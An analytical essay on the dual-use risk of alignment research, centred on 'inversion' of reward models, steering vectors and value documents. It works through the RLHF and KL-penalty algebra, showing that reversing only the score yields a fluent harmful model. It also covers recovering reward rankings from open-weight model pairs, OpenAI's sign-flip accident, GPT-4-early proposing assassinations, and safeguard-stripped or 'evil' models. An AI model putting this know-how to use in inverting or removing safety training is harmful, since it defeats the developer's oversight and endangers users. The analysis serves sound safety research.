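# Inverting a value function to produce a harmful model: dual-use risks of alignment research

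## How values are put into a model, and what dual use means

Alignment research aims to get AI systems to do what the people responsible for them intend. Much of the work consists of specifying what counts as good behaviour and then training a system until it behaves that way. This work produces things like a network that scores answers or a document describing how a system should behave. Anything that can distinguish good behaviour from bad might also help someone who wants bad behaviour. Inversion is the misuse of a value function, or the method that produced it, to pursue the opposite of what its makers wanted.

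A value function, in the broad sense, is any function that ranks outcomes or outputs from better to worse. An examiner who can always say which of two essays is better has a value function, even if she could never write it down. The danger of a developer's value function depends a good deal on its form after training and on who has a copy.

Developers add most of a model's values late in training. A large language model first learns to predict text, and at that stage it can continue a scam as easily as a sermon. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. A model at that early stage supplies George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida and a law on internet gambling. After the later stages of training, known together as post-training, a model names the president,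 adds his dates in office and stops. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, describe post-training as teaching a model that could play many characters to play one, the helpful and harmless assistant.

### Values as a score

The best-known way to put values into a model is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It relies on the observation that people find it hard to define a good answer but fairly easy to pick one out. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to language models, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI showed paid labellers four continuations of a text and asked them to choose the best. They then trained a reward model on these choices. A reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer, so that it outputs a single number instead of the next word. Training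 adjusts it until the continuation that people chose tends to get the highest number.

Training can then continue without further human judgements. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model's weights (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Simple changes in style took surprisingly little human effort. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that, with 5,000 comparisons, labellers preferred the trained model's text to the original's 88% of the time when the goal was a positive tone and 86% of the time when it was vivid description.

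Without a constraint, this procedure goes wrong, because a reward model is reliable only for text that resembles its training data. With enough optimisation, the language model starts to produce strange outputs that score well but that nobody wants. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, called the reference model, and add a KL penalty, which lowers the score as the new model's output probabilities move away from those of the reference model. The penalty is steepest where the new model favours text that the reference model would hardly ever produce. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still use it as of 2026. In the experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, labellers judged only the style of a continuation, so the researchers also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. Preference and fluency therefore came from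 separate sources, which greatly affects what happens when somebody reverses the score (the next sections give the formula).

In reinforcement learning, "value function" has a narrower meaning that is easily confused with the broader one. It means the reward that a system can expect from its present position onwards. Lambert distinguishes the two functions by the question each is used to answer, which is "How good is this whole answer?" for a reward model and "How much reward remains from here?" for a value function in the narrow sense. When a model writes a letter of apology, the reward model scores only the finished letter. The narrow value function estimates, at each word, how well the finished letter is likely to score given how this model tends to write, so the estimate shifts as the model changes. This estimate is an aid to training, and some algorithms do without it. Someone looking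 for a record of what the developer wanted would examine the reward model.

A reward model is an imprecise record of human preferences. When the OpenAI researchers did the four-way comparisons themselves, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time on two of the tasks. On sentiment, they agreed with the hired labellers only 38% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. On summarisation, the labellers preferred summaries that copied whole sentences from the article, apparently because copied sentences are quick to check. The reward model learned this preference from hurried labellers, and the model trained with it learned to copy. Anyone who reuses a reward model, for good or harmful purposes, also inherits its errors.

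RLHF can leave a laboratory with up to four things: the comparisons, the reward model, the reference model and the trained model. The laboratory chooses which of these to release. Ziegler and colleagues published their code, some of the human labels and fine-tuned versions of a small model. Few others did the same for a while, and Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) complained in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that very few open-source reward models existed. They are no longer scarce. Lambert's textbook now lists well over a dozen public benchmarks for comparing reward models, and its companion code includes an exercise in training a small one.

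Withholding the reward model may also achieve less than it seems to. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed how to train a language model on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. Their derivation implies that anyone with both the trained model and the reference model can work out how highly the training rated an answer, up to a term that depends only on the question. The score is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. The missing term is the same for every answer to a question, so it cannot change how those answers rank.

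This matters for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A customer who uses a closed model over the internet sees little beyond its output, but someone with the weights can run the model on their own machines, read its probabilities, inspect its inner workings and train it further. A developer that trains a model this way and releases the versions from before and after preference training has in effect released a way to rank answers, even if it published nothing called a reward model.

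### Values as text

Developers also write their values down in prose. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes at length the character and priorities the company wants its model Claude to have. OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec, sets out, among other things, whose instructions a model should follow when the company, a developer and a user want different things.

OpenAI describes its Model Spec as mainly for people, while Anthropic says it wrote its constitution primarily for the model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation". The Spec states the behaviour OpenAI is aiming for but leaves out the training recipe, and OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully live up to it. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* explains that Claude uses the constitution to produce training material for later models,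 including sample conversations, responses that fit the stated values, and rankings of possible responses.

A reward model learns from rankings of responses, and a capable language model given a written statement of values can produce those rankings in place of labellers. Lambert notes that many developers now use language models as judges in this way, though such judges tend to do worse than purpose-built reward models on standard tests. A person with only such a statement and access to a good general model can therefore build a usable but somewhat inferior scorer.

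Anyone can obtain the text. Anthropic released its constitution under a licence that lets people use it for any purpose without asking permission, and OpenAI has open-sourced the Model Spec. The text might not have stayed secret anyway. Willison (2026) recounts that before Anthropic released the constitution, Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long document about its values, and Amanda Askell of Anthropic then confirmed that the document was part of the model's training.

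A constitution affects a model only when someone trains the model on it or includes it in the prompt. Most of its principles, such as being honest and not helping with bioweapons, are already familiar, so a malicious reader learns little about good and evil from it. The company adds detail, especially about hard cases, and develops the tools and methods for turning the text into behaviour, which the document does not include.

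### Values as a direction inside the network

As a language model processes text, each layer passes long lists of numbers, called activations, to the next. Researchers have found that some traits of the output correspond roughly to directions in the space of these activations. Adding such a direction, called a steering vector, to the activations shifts the model's behaviour along that trait without changing its weights.

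Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, made a steering vector from a single pair of words. They ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, and added the difference while the model was writing other text. The model then continued a hateful prompt with a declaration of devotion. With a wedding vector added at the most effective layer, an older model mentioned weddings in more than 90% of its outputs, compared with about 2% without it. Later work mostly averages over many examples. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, define the vector for a trait as the mean activation over responses that show the trait minus the mean over responses that lack it.

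Because the vector is a difference, it has a sign. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) steers models while they play economic games, such as dividing a sum of money, by multiplying the vector by a coefficient. A positive coefficient moves the model towards the trait, and a negative one moves it away. Reversing the vector takes less work than reversing any other form of stored value. With a reward model, for example, somebody has to run the training again.

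The method is also rather unreliable. Subbiah and colleagues extracted vectors for 36 traits of writing style in two small open models. The vectors easily induced a formal tone and bullet points but hardly worked for rhyme or screenplay format. Strong steering made the text incoherent, vectors often lost their effect when the task changed, and combining several weakened them all. The study did not test vectors for moral traits, but its results give no reason to expect these to work better, since honesty and care for others are harder to define than style.

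Post-training seems to move a model along such a direction rather than create it. Lu and colleagues compared the activations of three open-weight models in their normal assistant manner with those of the same models playing hundreds of other roles, and found one main direction along which the assistant differs from the rest. For one of the three, they could also examine the version from before post-training, and it already had much the same directions. The model therefore seems to have learned both ends of the main direction, the assistant's and the opposite one, from ordinary text.

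This leaves a list of numbers that works only with the model it came from, and anyone who can read and alter that model's activations can compute it again. Only the laboratory can do this with a closed model, while anyone can do it with an open-weight one. Publishing the method does not give readers access to a model's activations. For this reason, Subbiah and colleagues used a closed commercial model to prepare their questions but had to switch to open models for the steering.

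### Two meanings of dual use

In its ordinary sense, dual use describes a technology that serves both civilian and harmful purposes. Nuclear physics is the standard example, since the same knowledge is used to build power stations and bombs. Whether something is dual-use in this sense depends on what a person could do with it. Reward models and steering vectors both qualify. A constitution qualifies more weakly, because a misuser would have to add a lot to it.

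Charlie Steiner, who writes on alignment, has proposed another sense of dual use based on the "tech tree" of strategy games, where each technology a player unlocks makes others available. In this sense, research is dual-use if it is an important prerequisite for both good and bad later technologies. The far branches of Steiner's tree are different kinds of superintelligent AI, some good for humanity and some bad. Many people are unlocking technologies at once, out of curiosity, for profit or in haste, and he expects somebody to build whichever superintelligence comes within reach first. Judging whether research is dual-use therefore requires forecasting what others will build on it, as well as examining the research itself, and the answer can change as the field develops.

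The love-and-hate vector could be dual-use in one sense but not the other. Turner and colleagues used their method to turn negative film reviews positive and positive ones negative, so the result is plainly dual-use in the ordinary sense, because a spiteful person could have used it as soon as it appeared. But if the weaknesses Subbiah and colleagues found persist in larger models, and nobody designing a very powerful system ends up relying on steering vectors, then the result leads to neither the good branches nor the bad ones, and it is not dual-use in the tree sense. Those conditions may not hold, since the models Subbiah and colleagues tested were small, and Lu and colleagues had already steered much larger ones with some success.

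Research on keeping a system's behaviour steady in unfamiliar situations gives a malicious person almost nothing to use today. But it could be a prerequisite for a safe superintelligence, and equally for an unsafe one that would otherwise be too erratic to work. Some writers use "dual-use" more loosely, for any alignment work that also makes AI systems more capable or easier to sell. This effect, called spillover, can happen without anyone intending harm. Inversion, however, requires someone to take a finished value function and reverse it, so it is primarily a dual-use concern in the ordinary sense.

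## The inversion argument, premise by premise

Alignment work can add to harm in four ways: inversion, redirection, removal and spillover. People who worry about dual use often fail to distinguish them. Each needs an exact definition, because an objection that defeats the inversion argument may not apply to the other three.

Suppose a company trains a model to advise people about their pensions. The model's value function, V, ranks possible replies by how well they serve the person asking, and any reply that would help cheat somebody ranks near the bottom.

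Inversion means using V, or the method that produced it, to pursue the opposite of what V was built to promote. Wherever V ranks one reply above another, the inverted system favours the lower-ranked one. For example, an inverted pensions adviser gives ruinous advice to everyone who uses it, including the person who inverted it.

Redirection means using an alignment method unchanged to instil a different party's values. A stockbroker might retrain the adviser on a new value function, W, that ranks the broker's own funds first. W can match V on nearly everything else, so the redirected adviser still explains the tax rules correctly.

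Removal means stripping out trained safeguards without instilling opposite values. The adviser still gives honest advice, but it will also write a letter that tricks pensioners out of their savings if someone asks.

In spillover, nobody alters V, but alignment work makes AI systems more capable or more marketable, whatever their values. For example, the honest adviser sells well, and the company spends the income on a more powerful model. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) traces this path for GPT-4: RLHF made the model more useful, so users were more willing to pay for it, and OpenAI had more to spend on later models.

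An innocent question is a good way to recognise inversion. Of the four, only a fully inverted model will reliably answer it badly.

### Four hard cases

Real systems are harder to classify. According to Guest and colleagues, OpenAI first used RLHF to make GPT-4 as helpful as possible, and then did a second round to make it more harmless. The version between these two rounds is known as GPT-4-early. Labenz, a red-teamer (someone who attacks a system to find its faults), reported that it did its best to satisfy any request, however deranged. When he played a radical who wanted to slow AI progress, the model suggested assassinating leaders of the field and gave names and reasons.

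GPT-4-early fits spillover best, since alignment training had made the model more helpful to everybody, including people with bad intentions. Its behavior resembles inversion, but nobody had reversed anything, and the model would have answered an innocent question well. Removal doesn't fit either, because OpenAI had not yet added the safeguards. Nobody has suggested that OpenAI meant to release the model in that state.

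Anthropic's researchers saw the same effect in their own models. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues found that systems trained only to be helpful became easier to use for harmful ends. Later that year, in *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues used a language model instead of human labellers to judge harmlessness from written principles. They had another language model score several models' harmfulness from 0 to 4 by predicting human ratings, using 256 replies to each of 64 hand-picked hostile prompts. The helpful-only model grew more harmful during training, while the models also trained for harmlessness grew less so. The researchers warn that the scores may be poorly calibrated, so the direction of the change is better evidence than its size.

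A model trained to play the attacker in safety tests is a case of inversion by the definition above, because it succeeds when it draws out a reply that the developer's value function ranks low. The developer's purpose is to find failures and train them away, so inversion need not be harmful. *Constitutional AI* proposes doing much more of this automated red teaming, and notes that it could spare people the unpleasant work of baiting a model. Whether an attacker model is dangerous depends on who can run it. The same is true of some model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study it.

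Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* that alignment methods are dual-use and that censors are already using them. A censor's model might, for example, refuse to discuss a massacre that the government denies. Building such a model is redirection rather than inversion, because the model answers most questions truthfully and withholds facts only on a list of political subjects that somebody had to draw up. Inverting an honest value function would produce a model that also lied about train times and football results.

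The distinction between inversion and redirection blurs when the values at stake concern a single question with two sides. West and Aydin (2024), in *The AI Alignment Paradox*, give the example of pushing a model from neutral answers about Vladimir Putin to favourable ones. By "misalign" they mean realigning a model to opposing values, without taking either side. That usage covers both inversion and redirection, so evidence for their claims has to be sorted before it can count for either.

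The last case, a model whose safety training has been removed, is the easiest to classify and by far the most common. Anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply remove most of its safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists this among the basic problems of open-weight models, along with the irreversible spread of copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes the technical countermeasures as immature. Such a model neither seeks harm nor avoids it. Since its helpfulness training largely survives, it behaves much as GPT-4-early did, although the two were produced differently.

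### The argument

The RLHF researchers raised the inversion argument themselves. Bai, Jones and colleagues wrote that "if you can optimize for 'harmless' then you can 'flip the sign'" and get a harmful system, though they called this the most naive version of the worry. Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Specifying good behaviour produces an object, such as a reward model, that separates good from bad.
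2. The training machinery works equally well towards either end.
3. Reversal therefore costs little once the object exists.
4. Someone with access would reverse it, by intent or by mistake.
5. The result is worse than what that person could have made without the alignment work.

The conclusion is that alignment research adds risk by this route. In rough terms, the amount is a product:

added risk = p × (harm from the inverted system − harm from the alternative)

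Here p is the probability that somebody carries out a reversal, and the alternative is whatever that person would have made otherwise. Premises 1 to 3 help raise p by making reversal feasible with few resources. Premise 4 puts p above zero, and premise 5 makes the bracketed term positive. If that term is zero or negative, reversal adds no risk, however often it happens.

### Whether reversal is possible and cheap

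Premise 1 has good support. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) describes training a scoring model on judgements based on principles written to target particular bad traits. The scoring model discouraged those traits, which required it to distinguish replies that showed them from replies that did not. West and Aydin state the general point: "knowing what's good requires knowing what's bad".

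However, the separation is only approximate. When Anthropic's researchers trained too long against their scoring model, the resulting model gave overly harsh replies and used stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues more broadly that a finite amount of feedback cannot guarantee that a system learns the intended objective.

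The bottom of the ranking is probably even less reliable than the top. Developers train towards the top, so they find and correct its faults, but they rarely have a reason to look at what scores worst. The lowest-ranked text might be cruel or just gibberish. To test premise 1, a researcher would need to examine what value functions rank last and whether a system that pursues it produces coherent harm.

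Some alignment research produces no such object. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) give the example of robustness research. They see no comparably direct path from it to misuse, because it aims to keep a system's behaviour steady rather than to change its goals. The inversion argument therefore covers only part of the field, mainly methods that learn from human or AI judgements.

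The developers of these methods largely concede premise 2. *Constitutional AI* states that its ideas "have a dual use", because anything that makes it easier to train a model to behave as its creators intend also makes it easier to train a harmful one. More recently, *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that one way of training models to behave consistently can amplify bad dispositions when these are coherent, and warns that an adversary could use the method for that purpose.

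Even so, a neutral algorithm does not make the whole process neutral, because the outcome also depends on the starting model and the training data, and developers have put far more effort into good examples than bad ones. They might also be able to make the model itself resist harmful training. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati et al., 2024) sets out what such a defence would have to achieve. A model has strong resistance if its measured harmfulness stays below a set threshold however long an attacker trains it, and weak resistance if crossing the threshold takes more training than the attacker has the resources for. The model must also stay good at harmless tasks and resist kinds of harmful data that the defender has not seen. Preferably, it can still learn new harmless tasks at the normal rate.

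A model that met all these conditions would be a counterexample to premise 2, because training would work on it in one direction and fail in the other. The relevant evidence is therefore a comparison of how much training it takes to move the same model in each direction and how capable the model remains afterwards.

Premise 3 is true in a narrow sense, because changing a sign takes far less work than collecting hundreds of thousands of judgements. Anthropic trained its scoring model on 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and 182,831 machine-generated ones for harmlessness, and anyone who reverses the finished model does not have to repeat that work.

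But for an outsider, most of the difficulty lies in getting access to the value function, paying for retraining, and keeping the model coherent. Someone who can only chat with a closed model has no value function to reverse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung make access central to their assessment because a method's danger depends on who can apply it. Reversal therefore takes little effort or money inside a laboratory and for some open-weight models, but is often impossible elsewhere. A fair test would compare the total effort and expense of reversal, including access, with that of getting equally harmful behaviour in some other way. West and Aydin also claim that better alignment reduces the effort and expense of reversal, which needs separate evidence.

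### Whether anyone would do it

Accidents and demonstrations already satisfy premise 4 in its weakest form. A coding error at OpenAI flipped the sign of a reward, and drug researchers deliberately reversed a model's penalty on toxicity to see what would happen. It is less clear how many people would reverse a reward or penalty to cause harm.

In February 2024, Rosati and colleagues searched Hugging Face, a website where people share models, for names that suggested harmful or offensive uses. They found 267 results for "uncensored", 43 for "toxic" and 21 for "evil". One of the seven models they describe as examples is an "evil" model whose maker reversed a standard preference-training objective while using ordinary alignment data. So people do deliberately invert objectives and share the results publicly, though this seems uncommon. The researchers report that people often make toxic and evil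 models for role-play or research, and they found none explicitly trained for fraud or other crime. But their search was quick and relied on keywords, and serious criminals would be unlikely to advertise such models.

A much larger survey supports the same conclusion but is not conclusive. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models with their safeguards removed, published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026. Other users had repackaged these models an average of 2.4 times each. The figures show a large demand for models that comply with requests, but they provide little evidence about demand for inverted models, because the survey had no category for them. A repository search that tested how models respond to innocent questions would be more informative, as would incident reports that recorded whether a harmful model had had its safeguards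 removed or its values inverted.

### Whether the result is worse than the alternative

Premise 5 is the argument's weakest. A misuser usually wants an obedient model. Someone running a pension fraud needs persuasive letters, accurate facts about the victims' bank and honest answers about what is likely to work. A model with the opposite of good values would lie to the fraudster as readily as to the victims. If he reversed only the part of the value function that concerns harm to others, he would get a helpful model that was cruel without being asked, which might well give the fraud away, so removing that part would suit him better than reversing it.

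A misuser who wants something specific and harmful, such as racist propaganda, can also describe it directly. He doesn't need to invert someone else's account of good behaviour. Doing so would give him less control over the result, because there are many ways to behave badly and a reversed score doesn't let him choose among them.

The applications that people build on uncensored models are consistent with this. 10a Labs found 1,643 of them on the code-sharing site GitHub. General-purpose chatbots made up 37%, and cybersecurity tools and document processing 16% each. 10a Labs classed a quarter of the applications as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. Most of these uses depend on the model following instructions.

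One reply is that obedience is a product of alignment research. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that without any prior alignment, catastrophic misuse would be extremely hard, and perhaps often impossible, because alignment techniques make an AI system predictable and useful. GPT-4-early supports this argument, since the tester's alarming results came from a model that had been trained to be helpful.

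The reply is a good one, but it supports a different conclusion. The phrase "without the alignment work" in premise 5 can be read in two ways. If it means a world with no alignment research at all, the misuser has only a raw text predictor, and almost any trained model would serve him better. The research has then helped him, but through spillover, redirection or removal rather than inversion. If it means today's world without inversion, the misuser still has an obedient model, and an inverted one would usually serve him worse. On either reading, inversion gives the ordinary misuser little that he lacked.

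Removing safeguards raises a similar question about the baseline. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that a technique does not make misuse more likely just because it fails to prevent it. When someone strips the safeguards from a model, the work that went into them is wasted, but it doesn't help the misuser. He benefits from the helpfulness training that remains.

Premise 5 holds in some circumstances, such as an accident, where nobody is choosing the best tool for a harmful purpose and the alternative to the inverted system is the good one the developer meant to build. It can also hold when the value function contains knowledge that the misuser lacks. Someone who cannot tell which of a million options is the most dangerous may be able to find out from a function built to avoid danger, which is why the drug researchers' demonstration is more troubling than a chatbot that insults people.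 And a few people may want harm for its own sake and not mind suffering it themselves.

Researchers could run a direct test by giving people the same task but different tools: a raw text predictor, an obedient model and an inverted one. They could use a harmless stand-in for the harmful goal and measure how much progress people made towards it with each tool. A second test would check whether an inverted value function finds bad options that its user could not have described.

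### From added risk to harm on balance

If all five premises are true, alignment research adds some risk through inversion. That would not show that the research is harmful on balance, because the premises leave out the harm it prevents. An unaligned system can do damage without anyone inverting its value function. Guest and colleagues also point out that a model aligned with its developer is more likely to refuse a malicious user, so alignment research can reduce misuse as well as accidents. The exception is when the developer has bad intentions, which they call the bad principal problem.

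Some writers argue that the danger is inherent in the concept of alignment. They reason that a fully aligned system does whatever its operators want, so alignment gives them the means to dominate everyone else. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that this depends on whose goals the system follows. If it is aligned with everyone whose interests matter morally, nobody is left outside that group for it to harm. Alignment also comes in degrees, and a system might be aligned well enough not to seize power itself without being reliable enough for someone else to seize power with it. They conclude that any trade-off between accidents and misuse depends on the techniques people actually use and on who controls them.

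After looking at current techniques, they think some influential ones probably raise the chance of catastrophic misuse by very advanced AI, though they call this "necessarily speculative". Their basic argument is the one about obedience, that catastrophic misuse would be extremely hard without prior alignment. They add that many of these techniques seem to give fine control over a system's behaviour, which is a worry about redirection more than inversion. Guest and colleagues describe four ways alignment work could backfire but still expect it to be highly beneficial, provided that funders and governments take precautions. Both groups weighed routes to harm whose sizes nobody knows, and neither measured the balance of benefit and harm. Inversion in the strict sense plays little part in either assessment.

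## What happens when a score is reversed

The sign flip that Anthropic's researchers described is a change to a formula. In RLHF, two signs can flip, because training combines a score from the reward model with a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model. Flipping only the score's sign produces a fluent model that does harm, while flipping the penalty's sign as well produces nonsense. The algebra behind this difference also helps explain an accident at OpenAI in 2019, when a model that was supposed to learn cheerful prose wrote only sexually explicit text.

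### What preference training aims for

Take a single question, and let y stand for any possible answer to it. The reference model writes y with probability p_ref(y), and the reward model gives it the score r(y). Training looks for new probabilities, p(y), that make this quantity as large as possible:

average of r(y) − β × KL(p, p_ref)

The average is over the answers the new model writes, weighted by how often each appears. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(p(y) / p_ref(y)) over the same answers. It is zero when the two models have identical probabilities and positive otherwise. The developer chooses β, a positive number that sets how large the penalty is for moving away from the reference model.

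One set of probabilities does better than any other:

p*(y) = p_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Here exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best model multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows steeply with the score.

The proof is short. Rearranging the solution gives r(y) = β ln(p*(y) / p_ref(y)) + β ln Z. If we put this in place of r(y) in the original quantity, p_ref cancels out and what remains is

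β ln Z − β × KL(p, p*)

The term β ln Z does not depend on p. The KL term is never negative and is zero only when p equals p*, so p* is the only optimum.

This solution is standard. Ziegler and colleagues used it in 2019 to check how close their training came to the best possible result, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) calls it the key idea behind a family of later methods. Training only approaches this solution. Ziegler and colleagues found a significant gap after two million practice continuations, though more training largely closed the gap.

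*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as updating a belief on new evidence. The reference model is the prior belief about what text looks like, the score is the evidence, and the trained model is the updated belief. On this reading, reversing the score means giving the same prior the opposite evidence, so everything the reference model has learned about grammar, facts and tone carries over. Because the formula multiplies the reference model's probabilities, an answer with zero probability under that model stays impossible whether or not the score is reversed.

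Korbak and colleagues show that, without the penalty, the best model would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring output, or share it among several if they tie. This would happen even if the score captured human preferences perfectly, because the objective doesn't reward variety or natural language. Ziegler and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a model without the penalty, using a classifier of product reviews in place of human judges. The model continued every story with the same string of words, including "easily easily easily!", and the classifier rated the result 99.97% positive.

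### Reversing one sign or two

A small example shows the effect of each sign. Suppose a question has only four possible answers and β is 1. The reference model usually gives a helpful answer or a dull one, gives a fluent and harmful one a tenth of the time, and occasionally produces gibberish. The reward model scores the helpful answer high, gibberish low, and the harmful answer lowest.

| Answer | p_ref | Score r | Normal training | Score reversed | −r − ln p_ref |
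|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 50% | +2 | 90% | 3% | −1.3 |
| Dull | 39% | 0 | 10% | 16% | 0.9 |
| Fluent and harmful | 10% | −3 | 0.1% | 81% | 5.3 |
| Gibberish | 1% | −1 | 0.1% | 1% | 5.6 |

In normal training, the helpful answer gets a weight of 0.50 × e², or about 3.69. The weights of all four answers add up to 4.09, so the trained model gives the helpful answer about 90% of the time and almost never gives the harmful one.

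Reversing the score while leaving the penalty unchanged raises the harmful answer's share from 10% to 81%, because its weight becomes 0.10 × e³, or about 2.01, out of a total of 2.49. Gibberish also had a negative score, but it stays rare because the reference model hardly ever produces it and the penalty still discourages it. The resulting model is therefore harmful but still fluent.

Training on the reversed score is harder, however, because this reference model already tended to be helpful. The reversed model has to reach a KL of about 1.5 from the reference model, compared with about 0.4 for the normally trained model.

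The last column of the table covers the case in which the whole objective changes sign. Training then looks for low scores and also for distance from the reference model, so it tries to maximise

average of (−r(y)) + KL(p, p_ref)

This equals the average of −r(y) − ln p_ref(y), plus the average of ln p(y). The second average is never above zero, and it reaches zero only when the model always gives the same answer. The first cannot exceed the highest value of −r(y) − ln p_ref(y) for any single answer. Both are therefore largest when the model always gives the answer with that highest value. In the table, that answer is gibberish, which scores 5.6, compared with 5.3 for the harmful answer. The model produces gibberish because the objective now rewards text that the reference model is unlikely to write.

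The margin in the example is narrow, and with slightly different numbers the harmful answer would win. In real language, gibberish has a much bigger advantage. The models of Ziegler and colleagues wrote continuations of 24 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,257. That allows 50,257²⁴ possible strings, so some must have a probability of at most 1 in 50,257²⁴, which makes −ln p_ref about 260 or more. Scores usually differ by only a few points, which could hardly offset that advantage unless β were very small.

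The third possible sign mistake is to reverse only the penalty. In the example, gibberish again gets the highest total, with 3.6 against 2.7 for the helpful answer. So two of the three mistakes produce obviously broken text, and only reversing the score while leaving the penalty intact produces fluent, harmful text.

### The accident at OpenAI

Ziegler and colleagues accidentally reversed a reward while training GPT-2, an early language model, to write happy continuations of stories. Somebody reorganised the code and introduced a bug that flipped the reward's sign. According to their paper, a flipped reward normally leads to incoherent text, but this bug also reversed the KL penalty, so the model still wrote natural language while aiming for the lowest ratings. It soon produced only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent.

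At first sight this contradicts the table, where reversing both signs gives gibberish. The likely explanation is that "the reward" has two meanings in the paper. It can mean the reward model's score, r, or it can mean the combined quantity that the training algorithm receives, which is the score minus the penalty. If the bug reversed the combined quantity, and also reversed the penalty inside it, then the penalty changed sign twice and ended up where it began, while the score changed sign only once:

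−(r + penalty) = −r − penalty

This is the "score reversed" column. This reading also explains the remark about incoherent text, because reversing only the combined quantity gives the last column of the table. The reading is a reconstruction, since OpenAI did not publish the faulty code, but it is hard to find another in which the model would have stayed fluent.

OpenAI's instructions to its labellers help explain why the reversed training produced sexually explicit text and not just gloomy prose. Labellers were told to choose the most positive and happy of four continuations. They were also told to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, and never to choose it even if its attitude was positive. This rule was meant to keep such text out of the model, but it ranked it below even sad text, which could still be chosen if the other three continuations were worse.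 Training on the reversed score therefore favoured explicit text.

The KL penalty did little to keep innocent openings from leading to explicit text. For the happy-prose task, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training to bring KL to about 10. If a model switches entirely to one kind of text but otherwise writes as the reference model does, its KL is −ln q, where q is how often the reference model would have written that kind of text. A KL of 10 therefore allows a complete switch to text that the reference model would have written about once in 22,000 attempts. If the faulty run allowed a similar KL, explicit text could take over even after an opening that hardly ever leads to it.

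The labellers may have unknowingly helped the model produce more explicit text. In some experiments, the researchers kept collecting human comparisons during training and retrained the reward model on them. They remark that the accident would have ended sooner if any labeller had been able to stop the process, as workers on a Toyota production line can by pulling a cord. This suggests that labellers were reading the output as it appeared. Each explicit text they rejected would then have trained the reward model to recognise such text better, and the reversed training would have used that improvement to produce more of it.

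The researchers at OpenAI were asleep during training and noticed the error only after it had finished. The only harm seems to have been that the labellers had to read some unpleasant text. The accident shows that a complete inversion is easy to spot, since anyone who read a few samples would have seen that something was wrong. Nobody acted because the people reading the samples had no way to stop the run. Writers on superintelligent AI have since treated the episode as a warning about systems that would be harder to switch off.

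### Reading the score back from a trained model

OpenAI had its reward model to hand. An outsider usually does not, but can work out its ranking from the trained model and the reference model. The identity that makes this possible, on which Rafailov and colleagues based direct preference optimization, is the formula for the best model solved for the score:

r(y) = β ln(p*(y) / p_ref(y)) + β ln Z

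In the example with four answers, normal training raised the probability of the helpful answer from 50% to 90%, and the logarithm of that ratio is 0.59. The logarithms for the dull, harmful and gibberish answers are −1.41, −4.41 and −2.41. Adding ln Z (1.41) to each recovers the original scores of +2, 0, −3 and −1.

In "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward function of the usual kind has an equivalent in the form of a ratio between two language models. The equivalent predicts the same human choices and leads to the same trained model.

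In practice the recovered scores are less exact, because the identity holds only for a model that has reached the optimum. The errors matter most at the bottom of the ranking, where the probabilities are tiny. In the example, normal training cuts the harmful answer to 0.12%. If training had stopped a little early and left it at 0.2%, the same calculation would give a score of about −2.5 instead of −3, although users would barely notice a difference between the two models. Comparing a pair of open-weight models therefore recovers the developer's preferences among ordinary answers well, but its ranking of bad answers less accurately. Even so, researchers reported in 2024 that safety training can be used to produce harmful output.

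### A drug generator turned round

The best-known deliberate reversal of a score comes from chemistry. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, it began in 2020, when the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to speak about how people might misuse drug-discovery AI. The company looks for treatments for rare and communicable diseases. Its chief executive, Sean Ekins, and a senior scientist, Fabio Urbina, decided to investigate the question with the company's own software.

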